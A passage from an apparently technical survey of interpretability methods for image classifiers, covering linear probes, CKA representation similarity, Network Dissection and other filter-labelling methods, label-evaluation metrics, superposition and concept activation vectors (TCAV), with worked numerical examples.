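p = softmax(Wh + b)

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the network as it is. The tester trains a separate probe for each layer and compares their errors on images that the probes have not seen.

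In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probes' classification error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 percent on the input to 94 percent after the first of 16 blocks of layers, 77 percent after the eighth and 31 percent after the last. Part of the early error arose because Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each feature map into a single number, which discards the positions of features. The probe on the input received only the average amounts of red, green and blue.

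A falling error means that information about the image is becoming easier to read. The network cannot be adding information, because each layer can only work with what the previous one passes on. Similarly, the digits of an image file contain everything needed to recognize a lion, but a person recognizes it only when the file is displayed as a picture.

Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault. They built a network with 128 fully connected layers, too deep to train in the normal way, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned to recognize handwritten digits. Probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half, a problem that the successful training had hidden.

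Such a fault is easier to establish than reliance on a cue, because a probe shows only what is encoded. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of models that look for hazards on construction sites, therefore combines probes with interventions. Its 710 test images form 355 pairs, and both images of a pair are always on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the probe cannot succeed by recognizing a scene. A hospital could likewise keep all photographs of one patient on the same side.

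A probe's results may also reflect what the probe has learned rather than the layer's features. A probe with too many weights can memorize its training examples, and a more complex probe can learn to calculate a property that the layer does not make explicit. One layer of Inception v3, another CNN that Alain and Bengio examined, has 426,320 activations, so a full linear probe for 1,000 categories would need more than 426 million weights. They used a random sample of 1,000 activations instead.

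Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this effect in language models. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels have no meaning, the probe's accuracy on them shows how well it can memorize. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A version for images could give each 3D chair a random label and test the probe on new views of the same chairs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large probe scores 96 percent on a real property and 90 percent on random labels, while a linear probe scores 92 and 55. The linear probe provides better evidence despite its lower accuracy. However, control tasks account only for the probe's capacity, so a highly selective probe can still read information that the network ignores.

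An untrained network provides another baseline. Hermann and Lampinen found that training makes task-relevant properties easier to decode. They also trained networks on images in which two properties predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, and the less favoured property sometimes became harder to decode than in the untrained network. This ranking matched how easily probes could decode the properties before training. Probing an untrained network may therefore hint at which property training will favour, although the evidence comes from artificial images.

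*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) refines this baseline with networks that keep one property of the trained weights and randomize the rest. It also describes a disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. Supporters of simple probes want to be sure that success is due to the representation, while others point out that a weak probe underestimates the information present. The choice should depend on the claim being tested. A simple probe is better for showing that information is readily available to the next layer, which also starts with weighted sums. To argue that a network has discarded something, such as a patient's sex, a tester should try the most powerful probe available, because a simple one can miss information that is still there.

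*Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) examines a U-Net, a CNN whose output is a map of the whole image. The network estimates depth from the way an object distorts projected stripes. The researchers trained probes at nine layers to predict either the object's edges or its depth. The average error was 2.82 times lower for edges, and they conclude that the network encodes outlines more explicitly than depth.

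That may be correct, but the study calls the probes linear even though each has four convolutional layers, so they may compute some of the information themselves instead of reading it from the features. The two errors are also hard to compare. An edge map is zero in most places, so even a probe that predicts zero everywhere could have a low error. Comparing each probe with a constant prediction, and with a probe on an untrained U-Net, would make the evidence easier to judge.

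A probe may also work only on the collection of images it was trained on. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) trained linear probes on early, middle and deep layers of CNNs and vision transformers to identify textures. Probes trained on the original texture photographs failed to generalize to images generated from those photographs. A nonlinear measure did find a relationship between the two sets, so the layers shared structure across them that the linear probes had missed. A ruler probe trained on one hospital's photographs likewise needs to be tested on another hospital's before anyone relies on it.

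*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) says that probes have become a standard way to rank vision networks, and that higher ImageNet accuracy is taken as a sign of better features. Ranking networks this way makes sense for someone who wants to reuse the features, but not for diagnosing an existing classifier.

### Comparing representations with CKA

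Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers, or two networks, represent the same set of images. A hospital could use it to check how much an update has changed the way its classifier represents images. CKA compares the similarities between images in one representation with those in the other. This works better than comparing units one by one, because two networks can learn the same features in different units or spread them over different combinations of units.

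Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA for this purpose. The usual, linear version works as follows:

1. Run the same n images through both networks and record the activations in tables X and Y, with a row for each image and a column for each unit.
2. Subtract from each column its average.
3. For each network, multiply the activations of every pair of images unit by unit and add up the products. This gives an n by n table of similarities between images.
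4. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables, add up the results and scale the sum so that identical tables score 1.

The same calculation can be written as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Reordering the units, rotating the whole representation or multiplying all its activations by the same number does not change it.

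Stretching some directions more than others does change the score, and Kornblith and colleagues argue that this is necessary. They prove that a measure unaffected by such stretching gives the same result for every representation with at least as many independent directions as there are images. A CNN layer can easily have more units than a test set has images.

One test of CKA used ten CNNs with the same ten-layer architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the test looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent for linear regression and at most 15.1 percent for measures based on canonical correlation, an older technique. CKA also indicated that wider networks learn more similar representations. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and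 CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, resembled each other in their early layers but not in their later ones.

A small example shows what the score can miss. Four photographs show a mole without a ruler, a mole with one, a melanoma without one and a melanoma with one. A "lesion" unit responds with −1, −1, 1 and 1, and a "ruler" unit with −1, 1, −1 and 1. The table compares pairs of networks that contain only these units:

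| First network | Second network | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Lesion and ruler | 0.71 |
| Lesion | Lesion and ruler, with the ruler unit twice as strong | 0.24 |
| Lesion and ruler, with the ruler unit three times as strong | Only the ruler unit, three times as strong | 0.99 |

In the first two pairs, a probe could predict the diagnosis perfectly from either network, yet the CKA score falls to 0.24 when the ruler unit becomes stronger. In the last pair, the second network contains no information about the diagnosis, but the score is almost perfect. CKA mainly reflects the features that vary most, which may not be the ones that matter for the task.

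The same weakness appears in real networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA failed a test of its sensitivity to principal components, the main directions in which activations vary. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) explains that removing the weaker components may hardly affect CKA even when doing so makes probes significantly less accurate.

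Davari and colleagues also demonstrated the opposite error. They shifted all the activations for one category in the last hidden layer of a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, without crossing the boundaries between categories. CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped to almost zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both with over 90 percent accuracy. Shifting the activations for one image out of 10,000 had a similar effect if the shift was large enough.

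Davari and colleagues then retrained networks to produce CKA scores of their choice while keeping the outputs the same. In one network, a plot of the scores between all pairs of layers resembled a Christmas tree, yet accuracy had fallen only from 85.9 to 85.5 percent. They accept that some of these changes may be rare in practice, but cite earlier work in which a few unusual images caused the high similarity between the later layers of large networks. They advise particular caution when the user does not know how a model was trained, as is common with models downloaded from the internet.

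Similarities between the input images can also raise the score. Two nearly identical photographs will usually produce similar activations in an early layer, whatever the network has learned. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two networks with heavily randomized weights on 20 images and obtained a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and a version of it adapted to CIFAR-10. They then calculated how similar the input images were and subtracted the part of each similarity table that input similarity explained. The scores became 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair now scored higher, as expected. The correction helps mainly in the early layers. In deeper layers, neither the original nor the corrected scores could distinguish networks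 trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 from random pairs, possibly because the two collections contain different categories.

Two networks that are similar on one collection of images may not be similar on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that whether the similarity carries over depends mainly on what the networks were trained to do, and less on their architecture or size. A hospital comparing two versions of a classifier should therefore use its own kind of photographs and include the rare combinations, such as moles with rulers.

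Newer measures address some of these problems. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) tests one based on functional maps, a technique for matching geometric shapes. Under increasingly large changes that kept the categories separable, CKA continued to fall, while the newer score dropped at first and then settled at about 0.78. This helps if the tester cares about separability, but a measure that is insensitive to such changes may also miss a shift in how strongly the network represents a cue. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a comparison in which no measure was consistently the best.

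Model stitching connects the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained layer. It measures how well the combination works instead of computing a geometric score, so it is related to the transfer test. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that stitching results are easier to interpret than CKA values, which have no intuitive meaning. The study also compared the two methods on images chosen to produce the same activations in the first network as ordinary test images do. On these images, CKA sometimes differed considerably from the stitching result.

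CKA results are most convincing when a different kind of test supports them. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA on a CNN that they had made eight times deeper by repeating its layers, which lowered its accuracy. More than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's, which suggested that they contributed little. The researchers then trained a probe on each layer and found that probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

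## Labelling individual filters with concepts

Rotating a layer's representation changes what its individual units respond to but leaves its CKA score unchanged. Suppose one filter responds to rulers and another to hairs. After a 45-degree rotation, one unit responds to the sum of the two signals and the other to their difference. The layer still contains the same information, but neither unit represents rulers alone. Labelling filters one by one is therefore useful only if training tends to put concepts into single units.

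### The dispute over single units

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that it does not. The usual way to interpret a unit was to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions in a layer's activation space. If φ₁(x) to φₙ(x) are the activations for image x and v₁ to vₙ are random weights, they looked for the images with the highest value of

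v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions in activation space. They used a CNN that recognizes handwritten digits and AlexNet, with images the networks had not seen in training. Among the digits, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top images for random directions in AlexNet also seemed to belong together. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

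The evidence came from inspecting small groups of images by eye, without a score. Every direction has some images at the top of its ranking, and a person can often find something those images have in common. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that this analysis does not explain what happens on all the other images.

### How Network Dissection labels a filter

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, replaced this inspection with a measurement. They combined several existing datasets into Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels come with an outline that is accurate to the pixel, while textures and scenes apply to the whole image. The method then treats each filter as if its job were to outline one of these concepts:

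1. Run all the images through the network and record the filter's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that the filter's activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation, and mark the area where it exceeds the threshold.
4. For each concept, calculate the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked area M and the outlined area L, added up over the images: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
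5. Give the filter the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

For example, suppose a filter marks 10,000 pixels in total, rulers cover 15,000 pixels, and 5,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 20,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25. Zhou and colleagues found scores above 0.25 for the best bus and aeroplane detectors in two deep networks.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the marked and outlined areas are equally large, they need to share only 8 percent of their area for the filter to get a label. But the fixed threshold in the second step keeps scores low for common concepts. If a concept covers 5 percent of all pixels, a filter that marks 0.5 percent cannot score above 0.1, even if everything it marks lies inside the concept. An IoU that would be poor for a rare concept can therefore be good for a common one. Zhou and colleagues report that changing the cut-off affects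 how many filters get a label but not how networks rank.

They also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that activated each filter most strongly. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, 71 percent of the votes on the automatic labels were positive, compared with 91 percent for descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. Some errors occurred because the labels had to come from a fixed list of concepts. For example, a filter that people described as detecting horizontal lines was labelled "crosswalk". In a skin classifier, a filter like that might respond to the marks on a ruler, but its label would not suggest this.

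### Rotating the layer

Zhou and colleagues used the filter scores to test the claim about random directions. They applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 filters in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, then ran Network Dissection on the rotated units. The number of unique detectors, meaning different concepts that matched at least one unit, fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses, and the number also fell when they repeated the test ten times on each of two other AlexNets.

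The rotation removes no information, because reversing it restores the original activations. To check that a network can still use the rotated layer, Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above it. Retraining raised accuracy from 50.3 percent to 51.7 percent with the rotation and to 51.9 percent without it. A network can classify about equally well with or without units that match concepts, so its accuracy does not show whether its filters are easy to label.

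The experiment also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated unit looked consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original filter. The top images alone would not have shown this difference.

Single units thus match concepts better than random directions do, at least for the concepts in Broden. A deliberate search for a concept may still find a combination of filters that matches it more closely than any single unit does.

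### How labels vary with the network

The concepts change with depth. The table shows how many filters in AlexNet had a description that human raters confirmed, sorted by type of concept:

| Type of concept | Layer 1 (96 filters) | Layer 3 (384 filters) | Layer 5 (256 filters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 44 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 64 | 23 |
| Object | 2 | 109 | 114 |
| Material, part or scene | 0 | 30 | 45 |
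| All | 57 | 247 | 194 |

The number of unique detectors also depends on the architecture. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This ranking partly reflects how many filters the layer has, since VGG came first when Zhou and colleagues divided the number of detectors by the number of filters. Tripling the number of filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer also produced many more detectors, but further increases added few.

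Networks trained to recognize scenes had more detectors than those trained to recognize objects in ImageNet, probably because a scene consists of several objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) points out that scene networks develop units for trees even though "tree" is never one of their labels. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, because its input contained no colour.

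A missing detector can also be a side effect of the training method. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets the network rotate its representation more easily during training. A skin classifier with no "ruler" filter may still encode rulers across several filters.

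Labels can also become wrong when a network is trained further. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet network on scenes, only 139 of the 256 filters in the fifth layer kept their concept. One filter's concept changed from white dogs to waterfalls. If a supplier retrains a hospital's classifier, the hospital would have to label the filters again.

### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

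Network Dissection gives each filter one concept from a fixed list. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the list and the IoU score but allows combinations such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many combinations to try them all, so the paper uses a beam search. The search starts with the best single concepts, extends each with one more concept, keeps the ten best combinations and repeats.

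*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* used logical formulas that combine concepts to label the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of this gain is automatic, because a longer formula is chosen only if it fits better. But the formulas also corrected some misleading labels. Network Dissection had labelled one filter "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-part formula that included baseball fields, volleyball courts and tennis courts scored 0.17, which showed that the filter detects sports fields in general.

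Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a combination it has dropped. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search that rules out combinations only after proving that they cannot be the best. With Broden's overlapping concepts and up to three concepts per formula, beam search missed the optimal formula for 9 percent of filters in a ResNet, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in DenseNet. The scores hardly differed. For the affected ResNet filters, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal search.

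Two labels with the same IoU can imply different things about a filter. For one filter, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the filter responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room, so no image supports that exception. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exception only to flowers, for which the dataset has images to test it.

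### Labels in ordinary language

A list of concepts cannot describe a feature that nobody thought to include. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a short description of each unit. Its training data came from people who looked at the image regions that most strongly activated a unit and described what they had in common. Three people did this for each of about 20,000 units from seven networks. For a new unit with top regions E, MILAN selects the description d with the highest value of

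log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term is high if a person would probably describe these regions with d. The second term lowers the score of descriptions that people use for almost anything, and λ, set to 0.2, controls by how much.

MILAN's descriptions of an AlexNet that was not used in its training scored 0.38 for similarity to those written by people, compared with 0.24 for Network Dissection. Scoring by similarity to human descriptions puts one-word labels at a disadvantage. MILAN also misdescribed some unfamiliar objects, such as brass instruments, which it labelled as noodle dishes, and it sometimes used vague phrases like "similar color patterns".

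CLIP-Dissect needs no descriptions of units at all. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts that converts both into lists of numbers, so that matching images and texts get similar lists. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, describe three steps:

1. Use CLIP to calculate how well each image in a collection matches each word in a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
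2. Run the same images through the network under examination and record the filter's average activation for each image.
3. Choose the word whose matches across the images agree best with the filter's activations, giving most weight to the images that activate the filter strongly.

The last layer of a classifier offers a way to check the labels, because each unit there scores a known category. Oikarinen and Weng ran this check on a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using the 267 categories that also appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58 percent of them and Network Dissection for 44 percent, although only Network Dissection used Broden's outlines. Labels for hidden filters are harder to check because training does not assign those filters a category. For 500 randomly chosen units, Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5 percent of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions to be a good match. CLIP-Dissect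 labelled all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes.

### When the top images share more than one thing

Methods that start from a filter's top images can pick the wrong common feature as its label. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons. If the cartons in its top images often contain cats, a labelling method may call the unit a cat detector.

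Their remedy is to find, for each top image, the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. A photograph of a cat without a carton would be a good choice. Let p be CLIP's list of numbers for the top image and n the list for the similar one, both scaled to length 1. The method replaces p with

p − γ(p · n)n

where p · n measures how similar the two are, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. In a simplified case with one number for "carton" and one for "cat", let p = (0.6, 0.8) and n = (0, 1). The original p is closer to "cat". With γ = 0.5, it becomes (0.6, 0.4), which is closer to "carton".

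If γ is too large, the subtraction may also remove part of the concept itself. Bouanani and colleagues still obtained more accurate labels with the subtraction, including for a skin classifier trained on ISIC 2019. Labelling is particularly hard for that classifier because nearly every top image shows a lesion, whatever detail the filter responds to. To tell whether a filter responds to rulers or to the moles beside them, a tester needs photographs of similar moles without rulers.

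### Language models that revise their own labels

All these methods choose a label once. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026) instead proposes and tests labels repeatedly. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet categories, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, a language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score. After the last round, the language model also proposes a general term that covers the three highest-scoring concepts.

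For one unit, the initial list suggested "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the language model used these to propose "weightlifting", which scored higher. On average, the highest-scoring concept came from the language model for 25 percent of the units and from the original ImageNet categories for the rest. LINE requires access to the unit's activations but not to the network's weights.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs. Erasing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. This is better evidence than a match between images and words, because the rest of the scene should stay the same. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or introduced other changes, so a failed test does not always mean the label is wrong. LINE also depends on a generator that can draw the concept, which is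 a serious limitation for medical images.

### How to judge a label

A label is good if it describes both what activates a unit and what does not. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show with a small example that some common scores check only one of these. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds to the first three, so the correct label is "pet". They compare three scores, treating the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active:

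- Recall is the share of the images activating the unit that show the labelled concept.
- Precision is the share of the images showing the concept that activate the unit.
- IoU is the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do at least one. It applies the formula from Network Dissection to whole images instead of pixels.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
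| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU ranks "pet" above both "animal" and "dog". Recall is perfect for "pet" but also perfect for "animal", because all three images that activate the unit show animals, and precision is also perfect for "pet" and "dog", because every dog activates the unit.

Asking people whether a label fits a unit's top images effectively measures recall, so Zhou and colleagues could not detect overly general labels from the ratings they collected.

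Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks for any metric. The missing labels test starts with a label that fits the unit and unmarks a random half of the images marked as showing the concept, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra labels test marks random additional images until twice as many are marked, which imitates a label that is too general. The score should fall in both tests. A metric passes if its score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of units, both in real networks and in simulations.

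Of 18 metrics, five passed both tests:

- IoU
- the F1 score, which combines precision and recall
- correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the concept
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages
- AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall over all possible activation thresholds

Eleven failed, and two gave inconclusive results. One of the two was WPMI, the type of score MILAN uses to choose its descriptions.

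Most failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit responds to ten of 10,000 images and its label fits perfectly. Removing the label from five of those ten images lowers accuracy only from 100 to 99.95 percent, too small a drop to pass, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

A metric can pass the checks and still be unreliable, so Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with known concepts to test whether metrics gave correct labels higher scores than incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation did best (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), IoU and F1 (0.81 each). Recall scored 0.67. Cosine similarity has the drawback of being sensitive to a unit's average activation. IoU probably does worse than correlation because it reduces each activation to "on" or "off".

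### Current benchmark results

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for labels in ordinary language. An image generator creates pictures of what the label describes, and the benchmark compares the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary control images. The main score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen control image, so chance level is 0.5. For units in the last layer, the correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

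Kopf and colleagues found that MILAN's labels for hidden units scored no more than 0.65 on any of the networks they tested. This may be partly because descriptions such as "white areas" are hard for a generator to draw. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which uses labelled images to find the concept a unit separates best from everything else, scored much higher. All the methods tended to produce worse labels in the earlier layers.

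Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with these two methods and with DnD, which describes cropped parts of the top images and has a language model summarize the descriptions. The table gives their results for 100 units in the last hidden layer of each of four CNNs. The first number in each cell is CoSy's AUC. The second is the correlation between the unit's activation on ordinary images and SigLIP's score for how well those images match the label. SigLIP is a model similar to CLIP.

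| Network and training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, objects | 0.97 / 0.057 | 0.90 / 0.041 | 0.85 / 0.047 | 0.77 / 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | 0.93 / 0.051 | 0.89 / 0.029 | 0.80 / 0.020 | 0.85 / 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, objects | 0.97 / 0.081 | 0.87 / 0.033 | 0.88 / 0.048 | 0.85 / 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.94 / 0.036 | 0.89 / 0.024 | 0.84 / 0.016 | 0.84 / 0.057 |

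LINE has the highest AUC for every network, but DnD has the higher correlation for both networks trained on scenes. LINE may have an advantage on CoSy because LINE and CoSy used the same image generator. With a different generator, LINE's AUC fell but remained above the other methods', and its correlation stayed about the same.

The AUC values overstate how well the labels fit. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that this type of AUC does not pass both sanity checks. It fails the missing labels test, so it can reward labels that are too specific. Suppose that a unit responds equally to all pets and that ten of 1,000 control images show pets. Generated pictures of dogs would activate the unit more than the 990 control images without pets would, so "dog" would score 0.99, and the more accurate label "pet" would score no higher.

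By contrast, all the correlations are below 0.1. SigLIP's matches are a rough measure of whether a concept is present, which may lower the correlations. Still, a label may explain very little of how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, even if generated pictures seem to confirm it.

### Filters with several meanings

Some filters do not have a single correct label. Mu and Andreas examined 128 filters by hand and found that 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Zhou and colleagues show a GoogLeNet filter that responds to white oval shapes and to jets. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), attempts to picture one unit in a fully connected layer repeatedly produced a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Researchers call such units polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes them partly to superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts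 than it has units, so several concepts have to share a unit.

The number of filters that count as polysemantic depends on which concepts have labels. Mu and Andreas found a filter with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", whose terms seem unrelated. The images showed that it detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. They counted the filter as meaningful, along with 27 others whose formulas did not seem to make sense.

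Network Dissection keeps only the best-scoring concept, even if several pass the cut-off. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) notes that the method was not designed for units that match several distinct concepts. If a filter in a skin classifier responds to both hairs and rulers, for example, Network Dissection might label it "hair", and a tester looking for rulers would miss it. LINE has a similar weakness, because its search may focus on one of a unit's concepts and miss the others, although its scoreboard can show more than one.

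A possible solution is to split the filter. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) starts from the image regions that activate the filter most and calculates the contribution of each filter in the previous layer by multiplying its activation by its weight. It then groups regions with similar contributions, on the assumption that different concepts reach the filter through different filters in the previous layer.

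Suppose that a unit adds up three signals, "fur", "strings" and "brown", each with a weight of 1. For dogs, the contributions are 0.8, 0 and 0.2, and for violins they are 0, 0.8 and 0.2. DUNE would replace the unit with two subunits. The first receives the whole "fur" weight and the second the whole "strings" weight, while "brown" is divided equally between them:

| Image | Dog subunit | Violin subunit | Sum | Original unit |
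|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Violin | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The subunits always add up to the original value, so the network's output does not change. This is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of many features and which reproduce the original only approximately. PURE, a method from 2024, also groups images by the filters that contribute to a unit and leaves the network unchanged, but it does not produce separate subunits that a tester could switch off.

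DUNE can find only the concepts that appear in the chosen images and activate the unit strongly. It may also fail to separate concepts that look alike. Hairs and ruler marks are both thin dark lines, so they could activate a filter through the same edge detectors, and the split would leave them together.

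## Testing for concepts spread across many filters

Splitting a filter helps when several concepts share it. A network can also spread one concept, such as rulers, across many filters that each respond to it only weakly. To find such a concept, a tester looks for a weighted combination of filters that responds to it. Researchers call this combination a concept direction.

### Why concepts and filters may not line up

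One possible reason is that training does little to align each concept with a single filter, because a network can work about as well with a rotated layer, as Zhou and colleagues found.

The other is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer holds more features than it has units. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the usual model, in which a layer's activations h are a sum of feature directions:

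h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the image, wᵢ is its direction, and the layer has fewer than d units. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up part of the others, which Shi and colleagues call interference.

Suppose that a layer with two units, whose values can be negative, stores three features: "ruler" along (1, 0), "hair" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "bubble" along (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up the products:

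| In the photograph | Activations | Ruler reading | Hair reading | Bubble reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hair | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Ruler and hair | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

A CNN replaces negative results with zero, which removes the interference in the first two rows. In the third row, the network detects both features, but only at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. Larger layers also have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke note in *Probing the Probes* (2025).

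A filter can respond to several concepts without superposition, because the concepts' directions may simply be rotated relative to the filters. Whether the cause is rotation or superposition, the tester has to examine directions in activation space as well as individual filters.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user chooses. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the user takes these steps:

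1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra image x, calculate how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly along v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇g(a) · v, where a stands for the image's activations, g for the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score, and ∇g for its gradient.
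5. Report the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

In a layer with two units, let the gradient for one zebra image be (2, −1) and let v be (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.80.

That number has to be compared with the scores of random directions. A classifier trained to separate two sets of random photographs also produces a vector, and its score can be far from 0.5. For example, if the last hidden layer feeds directly into the class scores, the gradient at that layer is the same for every image. S then has the same sign for all zebras, so almost any direction scores exactly 0 or 1. If random directions often score 0.80 or more, the result for stripes is unremarkable. If nearly all of them score between 0.4 and 0.6, the result is evidence that the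 zebra score is sensitive to the "striped" direction.

Kim and colleagues guard against chance results by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. A concept's score reflects only the sign of its effect on each image, not its size, so a concept that raises the zebra score very slightly in every image still gets a perfect 1.

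### What the original experiments found

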